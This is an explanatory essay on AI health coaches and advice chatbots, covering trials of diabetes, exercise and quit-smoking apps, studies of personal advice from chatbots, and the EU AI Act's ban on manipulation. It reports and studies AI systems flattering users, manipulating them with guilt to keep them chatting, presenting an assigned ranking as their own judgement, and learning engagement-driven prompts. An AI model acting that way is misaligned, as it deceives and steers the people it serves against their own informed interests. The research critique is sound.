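### What "non-inferior" allows

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a margin set in advance. Here the margin was 15 percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the human group's, and the true shortfall was unlikely to be more than 8.2 points. That is within the margin, so the AI programme counted as non-inferior.

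The result is compatible with the two programmes being equally good, but also with the AI programme helping eight fewer people in every hundred, or about a quarter fewer than the human coaches. The margin allowed an even larger gap, since an AI programme with a true success rate of 17% would have been acceptable against the human programmes' 32%.

Everyone in the trial was given a programme, so it can't show that either one worked. Two useless programmes would also have come out as non-inferior to each other. Lucky blood-sugar readings also make the success rates look more alike, because they are about equally common in both groups. The evidence that the human programmes work comes from earlier trials. Alive-PD provides some support for automated programmes, since its users lost more weight and had a larger drop in fasting blood sugar than people given usual care.

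### Patients who never started

Of the people referred to the app, 93.4% started, compared with 82.7% of those referred to a human-led programme. Timmerman Report concludes that the human coaches were slightly more effective with the patients they reached, while the AI reached more people. Dividing the successes by the number who started gives 34% for the app and 39% for the coaches.

That calculation assumes nobody succeeded without starting. If one in five of the non-starters met a target anyway, the rates among starters would be about 33% and 34%, and most of the gap would disappear. The two sets of starters may also have differed. Like the smokers who paid a deposit, people who waited for a group to begin and attended at fixed times may have been more determined than people who only had to install an app.

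A health service deciding where to refer patients should therefore look at results for everyone referred, as the trial did. Mathioudakis told Consultant360's *ADA's Scientific Sessions Coverage* that many earlier studies in this area reported results only for people who completed a programme, which inflates the results. But for a patient who would attend either programme, the human coaches could be somewhat better.

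The difference in starting rates might be larger outside a trial, where patients may have to pay for a human-led programme or wait for one to begin. According to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), the team paid the fees for the human-led programmes and stopped randomising people whenever no new group was due to begin within 30 days.

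More people also completed the AI programme (63.9% against 50.3%), but the criteria for completion differed. People in both programmes had to stay involved for at least nine months. App users also had to engage with the app in eight different weeks during the first six months, while people in the other programme had to attend eight sessions. Opening an app once in a week takes much less effort than joining a video call at a set time.

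### Software that learns what people respond to

Sweetch collects data on a user's location, calendar, steps, sleep, weight and app use, and uses it to guess what is stopping the person. If their calendar is full, for example, it treats lack of opportunity as the problem and picks a message to suit. Reinforcement learning adjusts later messages according to how the person responded.

Descriptions of Sweetch differ on which responses earn a high score. Abusamaan and colleagues write that the software checks whether a message "leads to action". Mathioudakis's slides for a talk, *AI for Diabetes Prevention* (2026), describe it as learning which prompts, content and timing "elicited engagement". The difference matters a great deal because action could mean a walk, which is what the user signed up for, while engagement could mean only that they tapped on the message.

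Suppose an app sends two messages to someone who has had a bad week. One suggests a short walk after dinner as a good way to start again. The other says their weight is up and asks them to look at the graph. The first might get them out of the house without touching their phone, while the second might make them anxious enough to open the app four times that evening. Software that learns from taps would send more messages like the second, even if nobody intended this and the software had no information about anxiety.

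A score based on steps, like the one in HeartSteps, doesn't measure whether users mind being prompted. A score based on engagement is an even weaker sign that users endorse the prompts, because people engage with things that worry or annoy them as well as things they value. There is no evidence that Sweetch learned to upset people, but users couldn't have worked out what it was learning just by noticing that its messages kept getting their attention.

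Abusamaan and colleagues explain that users could turn notifications on or off, but the software decided when and how often to send them. Someone who wanted half as many had to choose between all of them and none, so leaving them on is weak evidence that the person was happy with the number.

### More use and less satisfaction

The trial's participants rated their programmes in a follow-up study. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that the AI group started sooner, after a median of 11 days against 26, and engaged more evenly over the year. Yet the human-led programmes scored higher on every part of a 30-item acceptability questionnaire, and their lowest score was above the AI programme's highest. The largest gap was in overall satisfaction.

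At the end of the year, 46.5% of the AI group said they would have preferred a human coach, and 31.5% of the human-coached group said they would have preferred the automated programme. Each person had tried only one programme, so curiosity about the other could explain some of the answers in both groups. The 15-point difference is therefore better evidence of dissatisfaction with the AI than the 46.5% alone.

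If the developers had judged the two programmes by engagement, they would have picked the one that people liked less. Nearly half of the AI group said they would rather have had a human coach, though they may still have been glad of the app's help. The rest, more than half, did not express that preference.

Fewer of the app's users found its AI notifications helpful than its digital scale or tracking features. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 128 users. Half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, 47% said the same of weight tracking, and 45% of activity tracking. For the notifications, which the AI wrote or chose and timed for each person, 29% agreed.

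Notifications could have worked without people noticing, just as some of the BE ACTIVE walkers may have underestimated the effect of losing $2. Still, Lalani and colleagues accept that it is uncertain how much the AI's personalisation contributed. The trial may mostly have compared the bathroom scale, rather than the AI coach, with human coaches. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the scale and the tracker and randomising only the messages.

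Lalani and colleagues also found that the odds of meeting a target were 2.6 times as high for people who opened the app on more than 175 days as for those who opened it on 49 days or fewer. As with iCanQuit, the link may not be causal, since people who were already losing weight may have opened the app more often because they enjoyed seeing their progress.

### Bloom, a coach that asks questions

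Unlike Sweetch, Stanford University's exercise app Bloom holds conversations with its users, through a chatbot called Beebo that runs on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2026) based Beebo's style on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for changing and avoids telling them what to do.

Bloom grew out of GPTCoach, an earlier chatbot that held only the first conversation of an exercise-coaching programme. GPTCoach was designed to facilitate rather than prescribe, and Bloom applies this principle to every reply in two steps. The model first chooses a strategy, such as asking an open question, reflecting back what the user has said, or asking permission before giving advice. Then, following a second instruction, it writes a reply using that strategy.

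In the first conversation, Beebo asks users why they want to exercise, what they have tried and what gets in the way. It then suggests a plan for the week, such as a 20-minute walk at eight in the morning on three days, asks for comments and checks that the user is willing to commit to it. Beebo has no standard target for steps or minutes. If the user doesn't complete the plan, it goes back to their reasons and obstacles and suggests an easier plan or a different time. This process is a better basis for consent than MyFitnessPal's calorie limits, which follow from a goal weight whether or not the user can tolerate them.

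A coach that asks questions, however politely, still influences people through its choice of questions. If someone gives one reason to exercise and three reasons not to, the coach can ask only about the reason to exercise, and the person then hears themselves arguing for exercise. People who have signed up for an exercise coach can hardly object to being steered towards exercise.

### Five times as long in the app

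Jörke and colleagues tested Bloom on 54 American adults for four weeks. All owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch, did little or moderate exercise, and were at least thinking about doing more. Software assigned 26 of them to Bloom and 28 to a version without the language model. The second group also made weekly plans, tracked their activity, received notifications and saw a garden grow on their phone's lock screen as they completed their plans. They typed answers to the same questions about their motives, but the app did not use the answers.

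Both groups became more active than they had been over the previous three months, and the number of people getting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. Beebo's users had no clear advantage. Jörke and colleagues point out that detecting a small difference would take hundreds of participants, so the chatbot may have had some effect that they missed.

It's also unclear how much effect either app had. The study ran in May and June, after a comparison period that covered late winter and spring, so better weather may have got some people outdoors. The participants had volunteered to be more active, spoke to researchers several times, and were paid between $126 and $250.

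The two groups differed more in their survey answers. People with Beebo reported believing more strongly that their activity was good for them and enjoying it more. They also reported taking a broader view of what counts as exercise and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. These differences are only suggestive, because Jörke and colleagues asked about many things without firm predictions and so did not run significance tests on the answers.

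Beebo's users also spent more than five times as long in the app, partly because conversation takes time. The extra time came with no visible gain in exercise over the four weeks, though it would look like success to anyone measuring engagement. When the researchers asked what had kept them accountable, people in both groups mostly named the weekly plan, the garden and the notifications, not the chat.

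Jörke and colleagues suggest that the change in beliefs may lead to more exercise later. That is plausible, and the HeartSteps team has a similar hope for its next version, but a four-week study can't test it. The belief that one's activity is beneficial is close to the one Zahrt and colleagues changed with a short course for Apple Watch users. The course told people outright which belief it was meant to change. A chatbot can change the same belief over dozens of friendly exchanges that don't look like attempts to persuade, which makes it harder for users to reflect on the process.

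Jörke and colleagues found that personal touches like Beebo's increased engagement, but they also raise the risk that users will become attached to the coach or rely on it too much. Some of Beebo's users talked about notifications as coming from Beebo, while people with the plainer app called them reminders.

### Checking Beebo's replies for harm

Before the study, Jörke and colleagues interviewed four experts, including a former health coach and a doctoral student in clinical psychology, about what could go wrong. From this they drew up five kinds of harmful reply:

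- encouraging someone to exercise through pain or overdo it
- reinforcing an eating disorder or a poor body image
- handling other mental health problems badly
- endorsing guilt or low self-worth as a reason to exercise
- giving advice that is wrong or beyond the coach's competence

The second and fourth kinds of harm match complaints people have made about calorie counters. Bloom checks every reply with a separate filter for each kind of harm. If any filter flags a reply, the model rewrites it before the user sees it.

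The team tested the filters on 100 examples, half of them harmful, written by ten outside researchers. The filters caught about 96% of the harmful replies. But 22% of the replies they flagged were harmless, a share that fell by about half when the team changed seven of the researchers' labels that it thought were wrong. This is a sensible balance for a health coach, since a needless rewrite does little harm.

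The reported results for rewriting are even better, with only about 1% of harmful replies still rated harmful afterwards. But the team used the same filters to check the rewritten replies, so a filter that can't recognise a certain kind of harm would miss it there too.

The five categories also omit some ways influence can go wrong, such as when a coach makes itself hard to leave or keeps pressing a goal the user has dropped. A filter that reads one reply at a time would struggle to detect either, because each message could be harmless on its own even if the pattern over several weeks is objectionable.

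### Liking a message and endorsing its effect

Researchers often judge AI coaching by whether people like what it writes. In My Heart Counts, a Stanford project on exercise and heart health, people preferred a language model's messages to those written by human experts. This shows that a model can write an encouraging text at least as well as an expert, which is useful when experts are scarce.

Preferring one text to another doesn't show that people would be glad of its effects, because they are judging the wording before either text has had any. They might choose a flattering message that doesn't get them to exercise over a blunt one that would have led to a walk they were pleased about afterwards. A text that people like at first may also irritate them after weeks of daily messages, as the HeartSteps suggestions seem to have done.

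The preference may also depend on what people know. Someone could like a message for its warmth, then change their mind after learning that software picked a warm tone because it gets more replies. To measure endorsement, a team would have to let people receive the messages for a while, tell them how the software chose the messages and what effect they had, and then ask whether they approve of them.

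Experience with a commercial coach suggests that the first impression can fade. Jörke and colleagues describe a study of WHOOP Coach, a chatbot that comes with a fitness tracker. Its users had mixed feelings, and most often complained that the answers were generic and impersonal and that the coach focused too much on performance. The second complaint is about the aim of the influence, because the coach encouraged users who wanted to feel healthier to train harder.

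### Chatbots for people who smoke

QuitBot takes smokers through 42 days of two- to three-minute conversations about setting a quit date, choosing medication and coping with cravings. *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot trial that compared it with SmokefreeTXT, a text-message programme from the US National Cancer Institute. Among people who saw all 42 days of content, 63% of QuitBot users said three months later that they had not smoked in the past 30 days, compared with 38.5% of SmokefreeTXT users.

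These figures leave out everyone who did not finish, so they no longer compare the original randomised groups. Only 62 people finished QuitBot, while 117 finished the text programme. QuitBot ran on Facebook Messenger, which kept blocking access to it, and the smokers who persevered may have been unusually determined. Among those who finished, 39 QuitBot users had quit, compared with 45 people in the text programme. If the two groups were about the same size at the start, the result is much less impressive than the percentages suggest.

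The pilot also tested an earlier version of QuitBot. Users were frustrated that it couldn't answer their questions, so the team later wrote a library of 11,000 questions and answers and added a language model, GPT-3.5, for questions the library doesn't cover. The pilot's quit rates are therefore evidence about a scripted chatbot. A limited search found no published results from a full trial of QuitBot.

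QuitBot's designers wanted smokers to feel a bond with it, because people who feel close to a human counsellor tend to stay in treatment and do better. They gave it a woman's name, Ellen, and had it express empathy, show pleasure at seeing the user and disclose things about itself. It also told users that it was a bot, which makes the design much more honest. But it still expresses pleasure it doesn't feel in order to keep users coming back. Most users will see this as a convention, like a greeting on a shop door, but a lonely user may take it more seriously.

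Users may not want a bond with a chatbot. *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Acceptability of Perfect Fit* reports on a Dutch programme with a virtual coach for quitting smoking and exercising more. On a scale from −3 to 3, 77 users gave the coach an average of −0.27, which is close to neutral. They rated their relationship with it lowest of all. One interviewee thought the programme's set-up was great but said of the coach, "I actually liked that the least."

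A much larger experiment shows how easily engagement with an app can be mistaken for quitting smoking. *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement* followed 57,214 users of the Smoke Free app, comparing those who were offered a supportive chatbot with those who had the standard version. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| One month later | Standard app | App with chatbot |
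|---|---|---|
| Abstinent, counting people who didn't answer as smokers | 7.1% | 15.8% |
| Abstinent, among people who answered | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Answered the survey | about 10% | about 20% |

The chatbot more than doubled the quit rate by the first measure. But it also doubled the share of people who answered the survey, and anyone who didn't answer was counted as a smoker. Most of the apparent benefit could therefore have come from keeping people in touch with the app. Among those who answered, the quit rates differed by six percentage points, but only a small minority of each group answered, and they were probably the most successful. The chatbot may well have helped some people quit, but too many answers are missing to tell how many.

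Few chatbot trials have checked abstinence with a physical test. *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population* (2022) reports that only two other clinical trials of chatbots for quitting smoking were known at the time, and that its own was believed to be the first to verify long-term abstinence this way.

### Coaching people who have not decided

Most of the smokers in the app trials had already decided to quit, so the goal was their own before the apps began to influence them. Counsellors developed motivational interviewing largely for people who are undecided about changing, and a chatbot that uses it with them can change their goal. Bloom's participants included 15 people who were only contemplating more exercise. QuitBot offers six extra days of conversations to smokers who are still not ready to quit after two weeks. After early testers asked for more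 time, its designers let users postpone choosing a quit date.

A chatbot that helps undecided smokers think about quitting is easy to defend. Many have never compared their reasons for smoking with their reasons for stopping, and a chatbot may be less embarrassing to talk to than a doctor. But the chatbot's developers have already decided that the smoker should quit. A smoker who ends the conversation wanting to quit may have realized that they already wanted to, or the chatbot may have led them there by following up every doubt about smoking and none about quitting. The smoker might give the same account in both cases.

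Researchers could partly tell these apart by recording what people want before the first conversation, and by reading how the chatbot responds to someone who says they would rather keep smoking. The chatbot could reasonably check once that the person knows the risks and can get help later, but raising the subject every day would be wearing them down.

If a smoking trial counts only how many people quit, anyone who thinks it over and decides to keep smoking counts as a failure, and software trained on that outcome will learn to talk them out of that decision. BinDhim and colleagues used a better measure in their trial of a quit-smoking app, recording both how many people made an informed choice about quitting and how many stopped.

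## Advice from general-purpose chatbots

People who sign up for a quit-smoking or exercise coach know its goal in advance. Someone who asks ChatGPT about back pain, a job offer or an argument with their sister may not have a goal yet, and the answer can supply one. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. Users can often rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers train their models partly on human feedback, so it matters whether liking an answer at the time is good evidence that its influence was legitimate.

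### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial in July 2025 with 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Participants first chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their lives. Software then assigned most of them to discuss a problem of their own for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. A control group talked to the same model about their hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered follow-up questions.

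By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The hobby figure is high because the model gave advice in those conversations too, so the gap of 16 percentage points compares personal advice with lighter advice rather than with no advice.

Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. "Following advice" could mean anything from going for a walk to leaving a job, and some people would have done what the chatbot advised anyway. Luettgau and colleagues find the rate surprising because people in earlier studies often rejected advice from other humans and from algorithms. But nobody in this trial got advice from a friend or a doctor, so it can't show that a chatbot is unusually influential.

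The team also used software to rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the main advice in each conversation was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, with no sign that they were more cautious about it than about trivial suggestions. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. People may trust chatbots too readily, or the advice on serious problems may have been sensible. The trial can't separate these explanations because participants shaped their own conversations.

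Following the advice did not make people noticeably happier. The team combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people had clearly worse symptoms of anxiety or depression than at the start. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

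One follow-up question was whether the advice people had followed had made them feel better, and the answers were about the same in both groups. This question comes closer to measuring endorsement than a rating given on the day, because people had had time to act on the advice. However, it is about the result of the advice, not the influence itself.

The conditions were also safer than in ordinary use. The team told participants that the advice came from an AI and to treat it with caution. A filter checked every reply and replaced any that seemed harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

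Newer models have superseded GPT-4o, so the exact percentages may not apply to current chatbots. A single conversation is also very different from months of daily use with a chatbot that remembers its user. Giving GPT-4o participants' personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that this effect could be larger in everyday use, where a chatbot may know much more about the person.

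### Five days of personalised advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested personalisation in a later, longer trial. It analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a summary of the previous days' conversations. Another group's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The control group's chatbot had no information about them.

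Unlike participants in the trials of smoking, medication and exercise apps, participants in this trial reported whether they regretted the information they had shared or their decisions during the study. Neither personalised version led to detectably more regret than the control version, though a small increase remains possible.

This is useful evidence about personalisation, but it doesn't show whether people regretted taking advice from a chatbot, since everyone had used one. The question also came at the end of the fifth session, before most people could have seen how the advice turned out, which may take months for a decision like confronting a brother.

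On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less receptive to its advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can seem intrusive when it appears to know someone it has just met. But the memory version had no stored information to use at that point. They acknowledge that the two personalised versions also had different instructions from the control version, which may explain the result. Receptiveness rose in all three groups over the week, and the gap had narrowed considerably by the end.

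Using a chatbot every day seems to have mattered more than personalisation. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to rate it as more useful and competent. They also became more accepting of people sharing intimate information with chatbots or seeking friendship from them. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it can't prove that the conversations caused these changes. If they did, a survey after a week of use would partly measure standards that the use had changed, which is the circularity objection to asking people afterwards.

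The number of personal details in participants' messages grew faster with the memory version than with the control version, but the two groups gave similar answers when asked how deep and intimate their conversations had been. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that people may not notice when a chatbot's memory leads them to reveal more.

### How conversations can distort beliefs, values and actions

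Trials can follow only a few thousand people, and for ethical reasons they avoid the riskiest conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, over one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They call people "disempowered" in a situation if they hold false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values or what they did next, so the team mainly measured the potential for three kinds of disempowerment:

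- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot could lead someone to believe something false, for example by confirming that their colleagues are secretly watching them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** someone leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking it to decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** someone leaves decisions or actions that express their values to the chatbot, for example by having it write a break-up message and sending it unchanged.

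Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

Moderate cases were much more common when people discussed their own lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and below 1% for software development. A health adviser should therefore pay more attention to the 5% than to the reassuring overall rate.

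These figures are rough because a Claude model did the classifying. Its rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so the model could still have often confused mild cases with moderate ones. The 5% and 8% depend on that distinction.

### Conversations that users liked and messages they regretted

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in flagged conversations with the share in the whole sample.

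| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

One explanation is that people judge these conversations before they know the consequences. Someone who is anxious about a text to an ex-partner gets a polished message within seconds and feels relieved, but hasn't sent it yet. In the main sample, the team found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them to write, and many of them soon regretted it. The study's summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened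 to my own intuition".

People who had come to believe something false had a different reason to approve. Most of them still believed it, so they thought the chatbot had helped them discover the truth. Waiting a few weeks before asking would not solve this problem, because they wouldn't regret an error they hadn't noticed.

The ratings in the last two rows are low partly because of how the team defined these categories. It often identified cases by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Someone who sent a message written by Claude and was delighted with the result would not have counted as having acted against their values. The study therefore can't show what share of people who send such messages regret it, and that share could be small. The study could also have missed a good deal of regret, since people upset by the outcome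 had no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

A more basic weakness of the above-average ratings is that nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. People who bring a painful problem to a chatbot may be grateful for almost any reply that is kind, including one that helped them think for themselves. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain it. But users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covered a whole conversation, not just the reply that caused concern. So the data show that users did not generally object to these conversations, but don't establish that users liked them because of the disempowerment.

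It is also uncertain how much harm training on people's preferences does. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, and used a Claude model to generate 32 answers to each. They then scored the answers with a preference model, which is software that developers use in training to predict which answers people would prefer. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering replies were. That preference model had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so training on raw thumbs-up ratings might have worse results.

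### Agreeable advice about real arguments

A randomised experiment can supply the comparison that thumbs-up data lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe an argument and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

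Flattery of this kind can be hard to spot. In an example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such advice affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed an argument from their own lives with a chatbot. Software assigned half of them to a version that endorsed what they had done and half to one that disapproved.

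People who talked to the agreeable version felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the advice as 9% better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. Each person tried only one version, so nobody directly chose flattery over criticism. But the versions were assigned at random, so the agreeable replies must explain most of the difference in ratings.

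The experiment had no neutral version, so the gap could come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more apologetic, or both. The team had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. Nobody checked who had been at fault in the real arguments, and some people who felt they were in the right may have been correct. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed them, which avoids this problem, and the effects were larger. But all three experiments measured what people intended to do, and nobody followed up to see whether they apologised or were glad they hadn't.

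In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same replies but told some that a human had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected them just as strongly. Participants also considered the agreeable and the critical chatbot equally objective, according to Stanford University. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

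A label that reads "written by AI" is true but isn't enough to make people's acceptance of the advice informed. These people also needed to know that the chatbot would have sided with them whatever they had done.

### Advice that changed decisions without changing ratings

Flattery raised people's opinion of the adviser, but personal details can make advice more persuasive without affecting that opinion. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with some investing experience ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. They discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one in the UK trial, and then ranked the companies again.

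The researchers had assigned the model one of the six possible rankings without regard to its merits, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement. For half the participants, the model also linked its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that they would rather own something lasting than chase a quick profit. The facts about the companies were the same for everyone.

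Without these personal links, 35.0% of people changed their ranking. With them, 59.2% did, and they moved closer to the ranking the model was defending. People also rated the quality of the model's answers, whether its ranking was right, how likeable, intelligent, capable and ethical it seemed, and whether they would use it again. None of these seven ratings differed detectably between the two conditions. For six of them, the data make a moderate or large difference unlikely. The seventh, likeability, may have been slightly lower with the personal links.

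Participants who received personalised arguments did notice the model's influence on their decision, rating it at 5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 for the others. So a team that wants to detect influence should ask about it directly, because asking about quality may not reveal it. But noticing the influence did not prevent it, and people who initially disagreed most with the model moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they were less convinced that the ranking was right.

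Nobody invested any money, so the stakes were low. Personalisation also made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each company, so the new rankings may not have reflected firm preferences. Still, the experiment shows how a company could use a personal profile to steer customers between reasonable options without anything unusual appearing in its satisfaction scores. A health insurer's chatbot, for example, could steer patients towards whichever of two equally good treatments costs the insurer less.

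Presenting an assigned ranking as the model's own judgement was deceptive, so it was manipulation even when the arguments were sound. The researchers told participants the truth at the end and offered to delete their data.

### What approval can still show

Immediate approval is an unreliable test of legitimate influence. People can approve of a message before they see its consequences, as some Claude users did. An objectionable feature such as flattery can raise approval, and approval can stay the same while someone's decision changes. Good advice can also lower approval. The people who were told they had behaved badly liked the chatbot less, but some of them may have gone on to save a friendship.

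Users' disapproval is more informative. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. They had software pose as users and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity in the chat after a goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity drove the increase, not enjoyment. People recognised the manipulation and were more inclined to give up the app, so their ratings showed a problem that the usage figures would have hidden.

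High ratings therefore don't prove that nothing is wrong, although low ratings give a developer reason to investigate. The same applies to the purpose-built coaches, but the developer of a quit-smoking coach can also compare ratings with a breath test and with the goal the user stated at the start. The developer of a general chatbot often has neither.

### When people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues consider a more favourable explanation for the high ratings, that people may simply want to defer to someone else. Deferring is not disempowering in itself. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and strongly influences how the patient understands the illness, so every consultation has some potential for disempowerment. Most patients accept this because they want the doctor's judgement. A person with a sore knee who asks a chatbot which of two exercises is safer also wants an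 answer, and could reasonably be annoyed if the chatbot asked what exercise meant to them.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats every delegated decision as a loss. It also partly applies to moral questions. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, and count it as a warning sign when users regularly ask a chatbot to judge right and wrong. But people have long taken such questions to priests, grandparents and friends, and their judgements can still be their own if they understand the reasons and agree with them.

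The reply does not justify flattery, though. People defer to an adviser to get a judgement independent of their own, but a sycophantic chatbot returns their own opinion with an appearance of authority. The reply also doesn't justify a chatbot that argues for a ranking someone else has chosen. In both cases, people's approval was not informed, and many would probably stop deferring if they knew how the advice was produced.

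How readily people follow advice should also depend on what is at stake. Most people will let a stranger recommend a restaurant but want a second opinion before an operation. In the UK trial, people were about as likely to follow advice with serious, hard-to-reverse consequences as advice that hardly mattered. They lost nothing by this if the serious advice was as good as the rest, but talking to the chatbot for only 20 minutes gave them little chance to find out whether it was.

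## Rules for AI coaching agents

A smoker who takes advice from an AI coach usually can't check how the software chose that advice, so regulators and developers have to do some of the checking. The most specific law on the subject is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking it took effect that August. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

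### The four conditions of the European ban

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a practice must meet for the ban to apply. Suppose an AI coach repeatedly and falsely tells smokers that antidepressants keep people addicted to nicotine, and one smoker stops taking antidepressants and becomes severely depressed.

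| Condition | What the law requires | The antidepressant example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply or use | Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | A company has released the coach |
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The coach gives false information |
| Distorted behaviour | The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. They make a decision they would not otherwise have made | The smoker stops the drug because of the false claim |
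| Significant harm | The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | The smoker becomes severely depressed |

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques can apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission's first draft banned only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final version also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it applies even if the distortion is only an effect. The Commission gives the example of software that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or through reinforcement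 learning. A coach trained to maximise engagement could learn to make people feel guilty without anyone planning it.

Chatbots also make false statements by accident. The Commission would not usually treat these as deceptive techniques if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. But that allowance is for systems that aren't meant for sensitive areas such as health, so the developer of a health coach can't rely on it.

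The Commission considers a decision informed only if people understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Few users of any coach know that much about it. Their lack of knowledge alone doesn't make the coach illegal, because one of the listed techniques must also have impaired their decision.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant. A well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water would fall under the ban if a heart attack were a foreseeable result, even if its developer only wanted to make people fitter.

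The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices aren't binding. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) says that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Subliminal help to quit smoking

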